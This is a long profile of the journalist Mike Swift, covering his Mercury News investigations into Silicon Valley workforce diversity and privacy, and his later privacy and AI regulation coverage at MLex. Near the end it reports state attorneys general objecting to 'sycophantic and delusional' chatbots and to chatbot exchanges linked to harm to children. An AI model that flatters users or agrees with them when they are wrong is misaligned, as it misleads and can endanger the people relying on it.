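# Mike Swift: from newspaper reporting to covering privacy and AI law at MLex

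## Hartford, Stanford and the request for Silicon Valley's workforce data

Mike Swift is an American journalist who covers privacy, cybersecurity and technology regulation for MLex, a subscription news service that reports on regulation, enforcement and litigation for law firms, companies and regulators. LexisNexis has owned MLex since 2015. Swift's title is chief global digital risk correspondent. MLex uses "digital risk" to mean the legal and regulatory exposure companies face over data, privacy and cybersecurity. He reports on the subject and coordinates MLex's coverage of it worldwide. MLex's *Editorial Team*, an undated staff page, lists him under that title and mentions a December 2025 hire, so he held the post at the end of 2025 or later. That same month, MLex published his report on state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of US states) and their disputes with technology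 companies, and Law360 listed an article on children's online safety that he wrote with three colleagues. These sources do not establish whether he still held the post in late 2026.

Before MLex, Swift worked for newspapers, where some of his most substantial reporting came from databases and public records. The main example is an attempt, begun in 2008, to find out who worked at Silicon Valley's biggest companies.

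### From Connecticut to California

Swift graduated from Colby College, a liberal arts college in Maine, and became a staff writer at the Hartford Courant, the daily newspaper of Connecticut's capital. His MLex biography, *Mike Swift*, lists expertise "from the business of professional sports to computer-assisted reporting". In computer-assisted reporting, journalists find stories by analysing databases and public records.

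A front-page Courant report from August 1998 is probably an example of his sports business work. Sports Business Daily, a trade publication, summarised it and named the reporters only as "Swift & Davis", so the identification rests on the surname, the newspaper and the subject. The reporters wrote that Phoenix Home Life Mutual Insurance was considering an open-air stadium, good enough for the National Football League, as part of a $1 billion entertainment district on the Hartford riverfront. Phoenix hoped to attract the New England Patriots, who had reached an impasse with Massachusetts over a new stadium. Hartford's mayor, Michael Peters, confirmed that he had discussed the possibility with the insurer's chief executive but called the talk "very preliminary".

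Swift was still at the Courant when he won a John S. Knight fellowship, which brings working journalists to Stanford University for an academic year. JSK Journalism Fellowships' *Class of 2006* lists him among 21 fellows for 2005–06, alongside journalists from the Washington Post, the BBC, WIRED and the San Jose Mercury News.

He then joined the Mercury News, Silicon Valley's main daily newspaper. The exact date is uncertain, but he was there by 2007. The San Francisco Peninsula Press Club's *Greater Bay Area Journalism Awards* lists his work from that year, "Silicon Valley's Changing Demographics", as the first-place winner for continuing coverage among the larger dailies.

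In a story from that autumn, *Blacks see bleak future in Silicon Valley*, Swift (2007) compared new Census Bureau figures for 2006 with those from around 2000, before the dot-com collapse. The typical white or Asian household in Santa Clara County had almost regained its earlier income, while the typical black household earned about three-quarters of what it had in 1999. San Jose's black population had fallen by about 11 percent, to roughly 27,000, while the city as a whole grew.

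Swift also reported a split among black households that the averages did not show. The number in the county with incomes above $150,000 had risen by 29 percent, to about 1,200, while the number earning between $50,000 and $150,000 had dropped by about 1,700, or 20 percent. He then interviewed engineers, managers and executives about the reasons for these figures. They talked about layoffs, thin professional networks, cheaper housing elsewhere and the isolation of being the only black person in a meeting. Some told him that the valley's companies cared too little about hiring black and Latino workers.

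Census figures could not test that last complaint. The Census Bureau counts people where they live and asks what work they do, but it does not publish who works for Intel or Google, so a reporter needs the employers' own counts.

### Fifteen companies

Those counts exist because larger US employers must file an EEO-1 report with the federal government every year, listing their number of workers by race, sex and job category. The job categories are broad, such as "professionals", "officials and managers" and "service workers".

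The reports are harder to obtain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, refused when the business news site CNNMoney later asked it for such data, according to Speed Matters' *Silicon Valley Tries To Keep Diversity Figures Secret*. Journalists can also request the reports of federal contractors from the Department of Labor, which oversees those companies and will consider releasing their reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that governs requests for US federal government records. Exemption 4 of the act lets the government withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from somebody else, and the department gives a company the chance to argue that its report qualifies for the exemption.

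In early 2008 Swift asked the Labor Department for the reports of the valley's 15 largest companies by sales, as ranked in the Mercury News's index. *Five Silicon Valley companies fought release of employment data, and won* (Swift, 2010) describes what happened next.

Nine companies agreed to let the department hand over their data, among them Intel, Cisco Systems, eBay, AMD, Sanmina and Sun Microsystems. Intel contacted the newspaper to offer its figures directly, and its spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, told Swift that the company had "nothing to hide". Google, Apple, Yahoo, Oracle, Applied Materials and Hewlett-Packard objected, and the Mercury News appealed against all six objections.

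Government lawyers explained that Hewlett-Packard had not supplied a detailed objection when asked for its views, so the department released its data. The other five companies sent detailed arguments through their lawyers, and the department accepted all of them. Swift therefore received data on ten of the fifteen companies, without any ruling against the trade-secret argument itself.

Accounts differ on whether the dispute went to court. Mother Jones, the investigative magazine, reported in 2014 that Swift had "sued the department" and, after a two-year legal battle, settled for the figures of a handful of companies. CNNMoney (2013) also wrote of a two-year legal battle, just after a passage about lawsuits between companies and the government. Swift's own account mentions no lawsuit or settlement. He described an 18-month Freedom of Information battle in which the newspaper appealed to the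 Labor Department, which gave notice of its "final action" in a letter from one of its solicitors.

His version is the better evidence, since he made the request and wrote within weeks or months of the outcome. It also fits the result better, because a department that rules for five companies and against a sixth is deciding an appeal rather than settling with a plaintiff. Mother Jones may have read "legal battle" as "lawsuit". The durations are easier to reconcile. The Mercury News wrote in a companion story, quoted at length by the blog iSteve (2011), that the appeals had lasted nearly two years. That is about the time from the request to publication in February 2010, and the 18 months may cover only the contested part.

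### What the ten companies' reports contained

Between 1999 and 2005 the combined workforce of the ten companies grew by 16 percent, while the number of black workers fell by 16 percent and the number of Hispanic workers by 11 percent. If all three figures cover the same group of employees, the black share of the workforce shrank by more than a quarter and the Hispanic share by a little under a quarter. By 2005 about 2,200 of the companies' 30,000 Silicon Valley workers, or roughly 7 percent, were black or Hispanic.

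Management was even less diverse. In 2005, 296 of the 5,907 managers and senior officials (5 percent) were black or Hispanic, a fifth fewer than in 2000. Women's share of management fell from 28 to 26 percent over the same five years. Their share of all jobs fell further, from 37 percent in 1999 to 33 percent in 2005. At eBay, led by Meg Whitman, one of the industry's few well-known female chief executives, women's share of management fell from 36 to 30 percent in five years.

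The Mercury News's companion story, *Blacks, Latinos and women lose ground at Silicon Valley tech companies* (2010), compared these numbers with census data on workers in computer-related occupations. In 2008, black workers made up 1.5 percent of the valley's computer workers and Latinos 4.7 percent, and both shares had declined since 2000. Nationally, the shares were 7.1 and 5.3 percent, and both had risen. Hispanics were nearly a quarter of the region's working-age population. The number of white computer workers in the valley had also dropped, and Asians had become the majority in those jobs.

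The two sets of data have different weaknesses. An EEO-1 report covers everyone on a company's payroll, from executives to service staff, so a firm that outsourced its cleaning or assembly work could lose black and Hispanic employees without changing how it hired engineers. The census figures avoid that problem because they are confined to computer occupations, but they cover residents of the region rather than the staff of particular employers. Both sources show a decline, which makes it harder to attribute to a quirk of either one, though neither can separate the effects of discrimination from those of layoffs, emigration or the supply of graduates.

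The newspaper also cited a 2009 study by the researchers Simard and Henderson, which found that men and women in technical careers were equally likely to hold mid-level jobs, but that men were 2.7 times as likely to rise to high-ranking ones. That would fit a management gap that hiring alone does not close. The blog Shakespeare's Sister reprinted the newspaper's passage on the study.

The records the Mercury News obtained were dated and incomplete. They stopped at 2005, the latest year available when Swift asked, so the newest figures were about five years old by the time the appeals ended. The ten companies were also not a random sample, since nine had volunteered, and the missing five included Google and Apple, which many readers would have most wanted to see. Richard Ford, a law professor at Stanford, told Swift that such companies were especially important to study because Congress had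 written many civil rights laws in the 1960s for a different kind of workplace.

For 2010, the San Francisco Peninsula Press Club gave Swift first place among daily newspapers for a business or technology story, "The Diversity Decline", which is very likely this investigation. In other years the club gave him first place in the same category for "Tales from the Facebook house" and third place for a technology story, "Hacker Heaven". The contest is regional, covering 11 counties around San Francisco, and uses judges from press clubs elsewhere. MLex calls Swift "award-winning" without naming an award, and these honours are enough to justify the phrase.

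### The commercial-harm argument and its later history

The Labor Department would not show Swift the companies' submissions, so he could report their case only from the department's letter. William W. Thompson II, an associate solicitor, wrote that workforce data "can demonstrate a company's evolving business strategy". The reasoning seems to be that a younger competitor could see from a series of yearly reports which kinds of job an established firm was adding and cutting, work out how the firm organises itself, and copy that structure without making the mistakes that led to it.

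An EEO-1 report reveals little that a rival could use, though the argument is reasonable in principle because companies do guard their hiring plans. The report would show how many Asian women Oracle employs as "professionals", but not whether they write databases or sell them. John Sims, a law professor at the University of the Pacific, called the objections "absurd", and other employment law specialists whom Swift consulted were equally dismissive. The nine companies' agreement to disclose their data also undercut the argument, since Intel and Cisco had competitors too. Among the commentaries that followed, NBC Bay Area's *Google, Don't Be Hypocritical* criticised the contrast between Google's mission of organising the world's information and its silence about its own staff.

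None of this changed the Labor Department's position at first. In 2011, CNNMoney made a similar request for data on 20 technology companies, which *Diversity as a Trade Secret* (2019), a law journal article, cites alongside Swift's. CNNMoney had less success than Swift. According to Benton's *Apple, Google, HP and other tech giants again refuse to release workplace diversity data*, it got figures for only five of the 20 companies. Ten, including Facebook, Twitter and Amazon, were exempt because they were not federal contractors. The other five persuaded the department that disclosure would cause competitive harm, including Hewlett-Packard, which succeeded this time.

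The first big change came in 2014, when Google voluntarily published figures for its workforce. Its head of personnel, Laszlo Bock, conceded that the company was far from where it wanted to be. Men held 83 percent of its technical jobs, and white or Asian employees held 94 percent. Mother Jones had been asking the Labor Department for newer data on the valley's top ten firms, explicitly to update Swift's, and Google had told the magazine that it planned to release its numbers. Civil rights leaders and technology workers were also pressing the companies, so it would be a stretch to credit any one reporter with the decision. The release weakened the old argument against disclosure, since Google had now published much of what it had once described as commercially harmful to reveal.

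Oracle kept resisting. In 2018 it was among five companies that objected to FOIA requests from Reveal, the news outlet of the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, and the Labor Department again took the companies' side. Reveal sued, which Swift apparently had not done. Six months later the department reversed its position and told the five companies that it would disclose their reports. Sims, whom Reveal also interviewed, pointed out that a federal appeals court had upheld the release of EEO-1 reports over a company's objections in 1987. That precedent confirmed that the department could release the reports, but it was less useful to a newspaper when the department chose to withhold them.

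Another of the five, the data-mining company Palantir, had made the commercial-harm argument more specific, saying competitors could see where it had made progress in hiring women and minorities and poach them. Truthdig's *The Embarrassing Secret Behind These Tech Giants' Diversity Figures* recounts that Palantir's 2015 figures, once released, showed no female executives and one woman among its managers, so competitors would have found few women to poach from management. One company's figures can't establish why all five turned Swift down, but they make embarrassment a plausible motive for secrecy, as Sims had suggested.

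In one of Reveal's cases, a federal magistrate judge, Kandis Westmore, later ordered the department to disclose the reports of ten technology companies and rejected the claim that they were confidential business information, according to beSpacific's *Judge backs Reveal's suit to end secrecy around Silicon Valley's diversity*. The Center for Investigative Reporting brought a much larger case over the reports that more than 24,000 federal contractors had filed for 2016 to 2020. Shepherd (2024) reported in *Court Orders DOL to Release Company Demographic Data* that thousands of companies had lost their bid to keep the data private. The government appealed.

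On July 30, 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled that Exemption 4 does not cover the contractors' EEO-1 reports. The government did not ask for a rehearing. *Ninth Circuit Affirms that FOIA Exemption 4 for Confidential Commercial Information* (The Kullman Firm, 2026) describes the timetable the district court set on February 9, 2026. The department had to release the reports of five test companies by February 11 and those of the remaining contractors on February 25.

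Swift had no part in that case, and the ruling does not apply to the records he requested in 2008. But it rejects the Labor Department's reason for withholding data on five of the fifteen companies he asked about. A reporter in San Jose who made the same request now would still face some of the same obstacles. A contractor can object under a different exemption, and the court has yet to decide what happens to the reports of 621 entities that the department says were not federal contractors.

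## From covering Google and Facebook to privacy law at MLex

As chief Internet reporter for the Mercury News and its technology site, SiliconValley.com, Swift also covered what Silicon Valley's companies did with people's data. His MLex biography gives no dates for that job. In May 2010, three months after his investigation of the companies' workforces appeared, he reported Google's admission that its cars had been recording internet traffic from homes and businesses as they drove past.

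### Google's Street View cars

The cars mainly took photographs for Street View, the street-level images in Google Maps, but they also logged Wi-Fi networks. Each network transmits an identifying code, called a MAC address. Once Google has matched a code to a place, a phone that detects the code can work out its own location. Google collected the codes on purpose, but it now said that the cars had also collected, by mistake, some of what people sent and received over networks without a password.

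Consumer Watchdog's *Google Admits Vacuuming Up Data from Wi-Fi Networks, Apologizes* reprints the story in full, with Swift's contact details at the end instead of a byline. Google had collected about 600 gigabytes of data over four years in more than 30 countries. Swift compared that to 300 million printed pages, or two kilobytes a page, which is about right for plain text. But much internet traffic is pictures and video, so the comparison is more useful for conveying the scale than for estimating how much anyone could have read.

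Google found the problem because authorities in Hamburg asked to review the Wi-Fi data from the cars nine days before the announcement. Google said that a single engineer had written the code in 2006 for an experimental project, and that the Street View program had then used it inadvertently. Alan Eustace, the head of engineering, wrote that the company was "profoundly sorry". Google took the cars off the road, disconnected the data from its network, and promised to delete it and bring in an outside reviewer. It said that nobody outside the company had seen the data and that no Google product had used it.

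Swift's opening sentence stated the collection as fact but attributed to Google the claim that it was inadvertent. That caution proved sensible. When the US Federal Communications Commission later looked into the matter, the engineer who wrote the code invoked the Fifth Amendment right not to testify, according to eWeek's *Google Street View Controversy Continues to Roil*. The refusal left the commission without testimony from the person best placed to confirm Google's account, though it doesn't make that account false.

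In Swift's story, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that often criticised Google, asked whether the company had broken wiretapping laws. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy expert at Berkeley's law school, was worried about the MAC addresses, because a database of them could tie someone's communications to a location and make it harder to stay anonymous online. Google had meant to collect those addresses, including from networks with passwords, so deleting the 600 gigabytes would not have resolved his concern.

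### Two privacy policies

In March 2011 Facebook was rewriting its privacy policy in plain English. For *Facebook developing new privacy policy for users*, Swift interviewed the company's chief privacy counsel, Michael Richter, who said it wanted to innovate in privacy as it did elsewhere. Ryan Calo, a privacy specialist at Stanford, doubted that better prose would help. Calo argued that a policy can't be both short and thorough, and that "Nobody reads them." He was more hopeful about an interactive tool, according to another outlet's copy of the story, *Facebook develops new privacy policy* (2011). The tool let users build an advertisement and see that Facebook did not give an individual's data to the advertiser. A Mercury News reporter, presumably Swift, tried it.

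A year later, in January 2012, Google announced that one policy would replace more than 60, and it presented the change as a simplification. Swift (2012), in *Google's moves raise questions about 'don't be evil' motto*, explained that Google would now share data it had kept separate for services such as search, YouTube and Gmail. It could then combine a person's searches with their email, calendar appointments, documents and the phone numbers they dialled through Google Voice. Google spelled this out only after eight members of Congress had written to complain. Thirty-six state attorneys general also objected, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, called the take-it-or-leave-it terms a "somewhat brutal choice". Google still brought in the policy on March 1.

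The same article covered a competition dispute over Google's decision to feature its own social network, Google+, in search results. A search for Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, turned up a Google+ page on which he had never posted. Google replied that Facebook and Twitter blocked it from indexing most of their content. Danny Sullivan, who edited a website about search, answered that Google could still have shown public profile pages from both sites. John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google, gave Swift an explanation that covered both disputes. He said Google lacked the captive network of users that Facebook and Apple had, and would face "extinction" unless it knew who people were and whom they knew.

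Swift attributed the article's main claim, that Google was turning into a conventional company, to "Google observers", but he chose the incidents himself, and some fit the claim better than others. A $500 million forfeiture over advertisements for Canadian pharmacies, for example, has little to do with merging personal data. He also included a reply from Google's spokeswoman, Jill Hazelbaker, who asked readers to separate mistakes from strategic decisions such as the new policy.

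### The move to MLex

That article, from March 16, 2012, is Swift's latest known byline for the Mercury News. His MLex biography doesn't say when he started there or what his first job title was. He told privacy consultant Debbie Reynolds on her podcast, The Data Diva (2025), that he had been writing about privacy for 12 years. The episode came out in February 2025, but he spoke of events from the autumn of 2024 as recent, and twelve years earlier would be 2012. He had already covered Street View in 2010, so he was probably counting from his arrival at MLex, most likely in 2012 or early 2013.

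Swift remembered MLex as "a new startup at the time", although it was about seven years old. Its founder, Robert McLeod, had been a Bloomberg bureau chief in Belgium and filed the first MLex story in July 2005. In 2017 McLeod told Dewey B Strategic, a blog about legal information, that newspapers losing readers to the internet had dismissed their best-paid reporters, who covered complicated business and regulatory matters. The papers then bought such stories from news agencies and wanted them "watered down". McLeod thought specialists would pay for the full versions. In the first year four US law firms subscribed and 45 declined. By 2017 MLex had 85 reporters and more than 800 subscribing law firms and corporations.

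MLex started with antitrust and added privacy later. MLex founder McLeod estimated that antitrust law took 120 years to spread around the world, anti-bribery law took 40, and privacy and data security law took 12. The figures were part of a sales pitch, but the rapid spread of privacy law explains why MLex wanted privacy reporters. A company that operates in several countries has to keep up with the rules in each, and McLeod joked that its top lawyer's job "is to keep the CEO out of prison". MLex's profile for an OECD event lists regulators among its customers, so some of the officials Swift writes about may also read his work.

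These readers want to know what a decision means for their own company or client. In 2019 the FTC won a trial over how the chipmaker Qualcomm licensed its patents, but an appeals court overturned the result in August 2020. In *Qualcomm overturns FTC's antitrust win*, Joshua Sisco and Swift (2020) opened by calling the ruling a significant win for Qualcomm "and all licensors of standard-essential patents". Those are patents on inventions that a device must use to follow a technical standard, such as 4G for phones. General readers don't own such patents, but a lawyer for another company that licenses them learns from the first sentence that the ruling helps the client too. The first sentence of the Street View story, by contrast, told readers that Google might have been inside their home network.

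### His role and his stories

MLex has managing editors for the Americas, Europe and Asia, and Swift's work as a coordinator covers all three regions. In early December 2025, MLex's privacy page carried his colleagues' stories from South Korea, India, Australia, New Zealand and Brussels. He has shared bylines with reporters in London, Brussels and San Francisco, which is consistent with that role, but bylines don't show who planned a story or how much of his week he spends coordinating.

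Swift often covers Meta, Facebook's parent company. Krupa and Swift, in *Comment*, covered the smart glasses that Facebook announced in September 2021. Several privacy regulators were already concerned for wearers and for bystanders whom the built-in cameras might record. Clark and Swift, in *Comment*, expected 2023 to be "another bruising year" for Meta, with cases aimed at its business model and possibly more large fines.

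Swift also covered stories further from privacy policies. In October 2024, Swift and Roland (2024) reported in *Alabama man arrested in takeover of US SEC's X account* that a man had been indicted over the hacking of the Securities and Exchange Commission's account on the social network X. Prosecutors alleged that he had stolen the identity of someone with access to the US financial markets regulator's account, and that his false post made the price of bitcoin jump. Neil Roland was an experienced reporter on financial regulation, and the case needed both his expertise and Swift's.

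On June 2, 2025, MLex published a story by Xu Yuan and Swift about Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency. Kemp called protecting one's privacy "a never-ending set of chores" and wanted to make it more practical for consumers and businesses. Calo had described a similar problem in 2011, before California had an agency to work on it.

Some of Swift's stories are very narrow. One listed on MLex's *Data Privacy and Security* page for early December 2025 covers a single request in a criminal case. Lawyers for Aliaksandr Klimenka, whom US prosecutors accuse of controlling the money-laundering platform BTC-e, had asked a San Francisco judge to make the government hand over evidence. A day earlier, Swift wrote about ClaimsHero, a firm that recruits clients through social media and says it can do better for consumers than the usual class action against a technology company. A judge was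 worried its methods amounted to extortion.

MLex labels some of these articles "Comment", a term newspapers usually use for opinion but MLex uses for analysis and forecasts, which gives a reporter room to overstate. On December 12, 2025, in a piece on MLex's *Data Privacy and Security* page, Swift wrote that government age restrictions on social media like Australia's new ban for under-16s were "impossible in the US" because of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Two weeks earlier, his colleague Maria Dinzeo had reported that Mississippi was enforcing the country's toughest online safety law, and that neither a federal appeals court nor the Supreme Court had explained why it was allowing this. Mississippi's law requires parental consent and stops short of a ban, so both articles can be right. But "impossible" was a strong word while the courts were still deciding what the First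 Amendment allows.

### The Flo Health verdict

On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found against Meta in a case about Flo, an app that women use to track their periods. Flo's developers had built in a software development kit, a piece of ready-made code, from Meta. Through it Meta received users' answers to questions such as when their last period was and whether they wanted to get pregnant. The jury decided that this broke the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from the 1960s. Swift reported the verdict, which dealt with a question similar to the one Simpson had asked in 2010 about whether wiretapping law applied to Google's cars.

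In *Jury says Meta violated California wiretapping law in first Big Tech privacy*, Swift and Dinzeo (2025) reported that the jurors reached a unanimous verdict in just three hours. They wrote that software development kits are common across the industry, and that the verdict threatened "a key element of the commercial Internet", might bring more lawsuits and could prompt legislators to reform the law.

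Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women’s Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025) appeared more than two hours earlier and agrees on the main facts. It opened with the millions of women whose data Meta had secretly recorded. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* (2025) called the case a blueprint for suing technology companies. The law carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation, so every 200,000 violations would add $1 billion, and Meta has said that damages could run to several billion dollars. Bloomberg Law reported the verdict first, but MLex was quicker to explain what it meant for other companies. Both sell subscriptions to lawyers, so they differ in emphasis rather than audience.

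### Reporting and opinion

The opening of the Flo story mentions that legislators might change the wiretapping law but takes no position on whether they should. Swift shares his opinions much more freely when he speaks for himself. Reynolds invited him onto The Data Diva after seeing his comments online, and introduced the episode with a notice that guests' views are their own.

When she asked about safety, he described a lawsuit over AirTags, Apple's small tracking devices, which abusers have hidden in women's cars. He reported both the allegation that Apple had done too little to prevent this and Apple's reply that it had taken specific steps. He was blunter about 23andMe, the DNA-testing company, which had proposed to settle a data breach case partly by paying for credit monitoring. He pointed out that no card company had ever asked him for his DNA, and he thought the monitoring had no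 value because so many companies had already offered it to everyone.

Swift's own opinions are harder to tell from those of the people he covered in his account of Clearview AI, which built a huge database of faces for facial recognition. Clearview had offered the people suing it almost a quarter of the company's value if it went public. Swift had just written about class members who objected that they would now have to cheer for the company that had taken their privacy. He told Reynolds that this "doesn't make any sense at all", which could be the objectors' view or his own. In print, a quotation or an attribution would normally show whose view it was.

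Swift reported that FTC officials had been arguing that "notice and choice" no longer worked because nobody reads privacy policies. Under that approach, a company may use data as it likes once it has published a policy and people have accepted it. Swift added his own view that Congress should pass a national privacy law and that there should be limits on how much data companies collect about adults and how long they keep it.

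This was close to the FTC's position. In September 2024 the agency had published a Section 6(b) study, an inquiry in which it orders companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law. EPIC's *FTC Report on Streaming and Social Media Companies Emphasizes Privacy, Security* (2024) recounts that the study described vast surveillance by companies including Meta, YouTube and Reddit, even of people who did not use their services, and called on Congress to act. It's reasonable for a reporter to reach the same conclusion after a decade on the subject, but readers of his FTC coverage should know that he shares the agency's view on this point.

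### What the paywall costs

Swift's newspaper stories reached readers beyond his own paper. A news service distributed the 2012 Google article, a paper in Spokane, Washington, ran the Facebook one, and Consumer Watchdog put the Street View story on its website. At MLex, a non-subscriber who opens the Qualcomm story sees one full sentence and part of a second, which breaks off in the middle of a quotation from the ruling. The amount of free text varies by story. The free summary of the Flo verdict covers who won, under which law and why it matters. Subscribers pay for the detail, along with custom alerts and files that collect the documents in a case.

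The subscriptions also pay for work that a general newspaper has little reason to fund, such as following one evidence request in the BTC-e prosecution. McLeod's account suggests that newspapers had stopped paying for much of this work before MLex came along. But privacy cases often involve millions of people who will never subscribe, and some of them have decisions to make. Swift told listeners of Reynolds's free podcast that a judge had not yet approved the 23andMe settlement and that customers could still file an objection.

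## Reporting on AI regulation and litigation

In December 2024 MLex launched a separate news service, MLex Artificial Intelligence, and put Swift in charge of it with Matthew Newman, another of its chief correspondents. Swift had mentioned the plan at the end of his interview on The Data Diva. He said MLex would write much more about AI and privacy, and about copyright, including whether training AI systems on copyrighted work is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

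### How the service divides the subject

Many disputes about AI fall under laws older than the technology, and the service covers them by field of law. LexisNexis's launch announcement lists antitrust, mergers, consumer protection, data privacy, cybersecurity and product liability. A single chatbot can raise questions in several of these fields. Privacy law covers the personal data its developer collects, antitrust law covers the developer's deals with larger companies, and consumer protection law forbids misleading users. If hackers steal users' conversations, that is a cybersecurity matter, and if the chatbot harms someone, a court may have to decide whether it was a defective product. The service also follows laws written specifically for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act. MLex's *Unparalleled coverage of AI developments* lists that act along with bills in US state legislatures and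 lawsuits over defamation by chatbots.

In the announcement, Swift called regulatory enforcement "legal combat" and promised readers "every battle, not just who won the war", meaning the steps of a case as well as its outcome. The statement was marketing for a new MLex subscription. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, repeated most of it and added that MLex had more than 70 journalists in 15 bureaus.

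He also said the service provided rich coverage every day from North America, Europe, Asia, South America and Australia. The front page of MLex's AI service listed 32 stories on two days in September and December 2025. They included stories from Brussels, Seoul and Beijing and one about facial recognition in Australian shops, but none from South America. This small sample supports most of his claim. Swift wrote or co-wrote four of the 32 stories, all four in the "Comment" section.

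His known AI stories all date from 2025, so what happened in these disputes afterwards comes from other reporters.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2025, Swift posted about the FTC's study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. He highlighted the issues of engineering talent, computing power, switching costs and access to sensitive information.

A partnership could weaken competition even without a merger. Training a large AI model takes scarce engineers and a lot of computing power, so a deal that ties up both leaves less for rivals. A developer that builds its products around one company's data centres may find it expensive to move to another's. The computing supplier may also learn technical and business details that its competitors can't see.

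Swift had already told Reynolds that privacy and antitrust were "inextricably linked", because a company can use personal data to control a market. His example was a lawsuit in which Texas and other states made both privacy and antitrust claims about Google's advertising business. In the Microsoft partnership, the sensitive information belongs mainly to the AI developer rather than to consumers, but the competition problem is similar because one company knows something valuable that its rivals don't.

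### Copied books, songs and posts

Three of Swift's six known AI stories deal with material that AI companies copied or with what their systems made from it. In the earliest, *OpenAI moves to narrow authors' 'radically changed' infringement claims*, Swift and Whitford (2025) reported in July that OpenAI wanted the judge to exclude part of a New York lawsuit by the Authors Guild and writers including the legal novelist John Grisham.

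The authors had first objected to OpenAI training its models on their books. OpenAI said they were now arguing a "much broader" theory that ChatGPT's answers also infringed their copyright. The authors alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT had produced a sequel to Grisham's *King of Torts* with characters from his other novels. OpenAI replied that they had not meaningfully described what such outputs contained.

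A court could rule differently on the two claims, deciding that training on Grisham's novels is fair use but that a chatbot may not write a new one with his characters. A dispute over which claims belong in a complaint, long before any verdict, is the kind of step Swift had promised to cover for subscribers.

News publishers are also suing OpenAI and Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Director Warned AI Training Could Be 'Largest Theft of Labor'* (2026) describes newly unredacted court papers in which staff at both companies discussed how AI training could harm creators. The publishers also pointed to falling traffic to news sites. Judges deciding on fair use consider, among other factors, whether the copying damages the market for the original, so the traffic figures may matter more than an employee's opinion. The case was still under way in September 2026.

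Swift turned from books to music in September 2025, asking in *AI 'slop' hits worrisome note for recording industry* (Swift, 2025) whether regulation could stop the spread of "AI slop", a dismissive name for mass-produced machine content. The French streaming service Deezer had introduced a tool to detect AI-generated music, which it found made up 10 percent of uploads at the start of 2025 and 18 percent by April. Time (2026) reported that the share was 34 percent by November, or 50,000 tracks a day, and that Sony Music had requested the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs impersonating its artists. The Deezer figures count uploads, so they don't show how often people listened to the tracks.

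Swift described two possible remedies for the flood of AI-generated music. One was a new content standard that would label work by humans, because he thought flagging everything made by AI was an "impossible problem". The other was litigation over the use of copyrighted music and lyrics, which the recording industry preferred for the time being. The lawsuits might make AI companies pay for the songs they train on, but would not necessarily reduce the flood, since a company with a licence could generate just as many tracks. Labelling would help listeners who care whether a person wrote a song, but would do little else.

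The slop article also mentioned that Reddit, the discussion site, faced a mass of machine-generated text and images. Swift wrote about Reddit again on December 9, 2025, in MLex's *Reddit, aiming to be internet's 'most human' place, battles, benefits from AI*. He wrote that Reddit had "a complicated relationship with AI" and had recently sued two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, alleging that they had illegally scraped its content (used software to copy it in bulk) to train their models.

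The benefits in his headline include Reddit's licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI. AI-generated answers also cite Reddit more than any other site, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Reddit has its own AI search tool, Reddit Answers, which runs on Google's Gemini model. In its suit against Anthropic, Reddit alleged that the company had scraped the site more than a hundred thousand times after saying it had stopped. So Reddit objects to unpaid copying rather than to AI training itself.

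It is legally unclear how far a website can control the copying of public pages that its users wrote. A week after Swift's article, Whitford reported for MLex on a setback for publishers in a New York federal court. The judge thought the news publisher Ziff Davis's robots.txt files, which ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages, were about as much of a barrier as a lawn sign. The decision was not about Reddit, but it suggests that a site in a similar position needs to do more than ask crawlers to stay away. Reddit had already begun blocking most crawlers and requiring AI companies to buy licences.

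Fortune (2026) argued in June that Reddit's real value may lie in its millions of conversations. Reddit's advertising business also depends on volunteers who, as its executive Jen Wong put it, are "not on our payroll". Its complaint that others profit from the site's conversations without paying is awkward because it doesn't pay the volunteers either. Reddit will also have less to license if machine-written posts replace human conversations.

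### Chatbots and the state attorneys general

The other three stories are about officials who enforce consumer protection law. In September 2025 Swift and his colleague Madeline Hughes interviewed Chris Mufarrige, the new head of consumer protection at the FTC, for *US FTC consumer protection chief Mufarrige to focus on 'kitchen-table' issues* (Swift and Hughes, 2025). They wrote that his first seven months had been so quiet that working out his priorities was like "reading tea leaves". They asked him how the agency's investigation of AI chatbots fitted the approach of its new Republican leadership. He told them that the departure of senior officials after the Trump administration's spending cuts gave younger staff a chance to grow.

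Mufarrige described the limits of that approach in an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site. He said the FTC's main AI concern was fraud and that it was not focused on "substantive regulation of AI", which he didn't think should be its role. The agency relies on Section 5 of its founding law, which forbids companies to deceive consumers, including about their chatbots. Section 5 is less obviously useful when a chatbot turns out to be bad for children but the company has told the truth about it.

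State attorneys general were more willing to take that on. In *Advocates tell US state AGs the next frontier in addictive harms*, Hughes and Swift (2025) reported that social media safety campaigners argued at a conference of the attorneys general on December 8, 2025, that children's use of AI chatbots was the new fight for online safety.

Two days later, 42 attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025) summarises their letter, which cited inappropriate conversations with children and chatbot exchanges that they said had led to hospital admissions, murders and suicides. They asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings (according to a press release from the Connecticut Attorney General), all of which manufacturers of cars or medicines already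 use.

On December 11, in *As Tong takes leadership of attorneys general, states confront tech on AI*, Swift (2025) reported on Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, who had begun a one-year term that week as president of the National Association of Attorneys General. According to Swift, Tong saw the states' lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube as successors to their cases over tobacco and opioids, because all three involved addiction. Tong called the litigation over social media addiction "the defining fight of our time". Swift wrote that the states under Tong also opposed "sycophantic and delusional" chatbots. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong.

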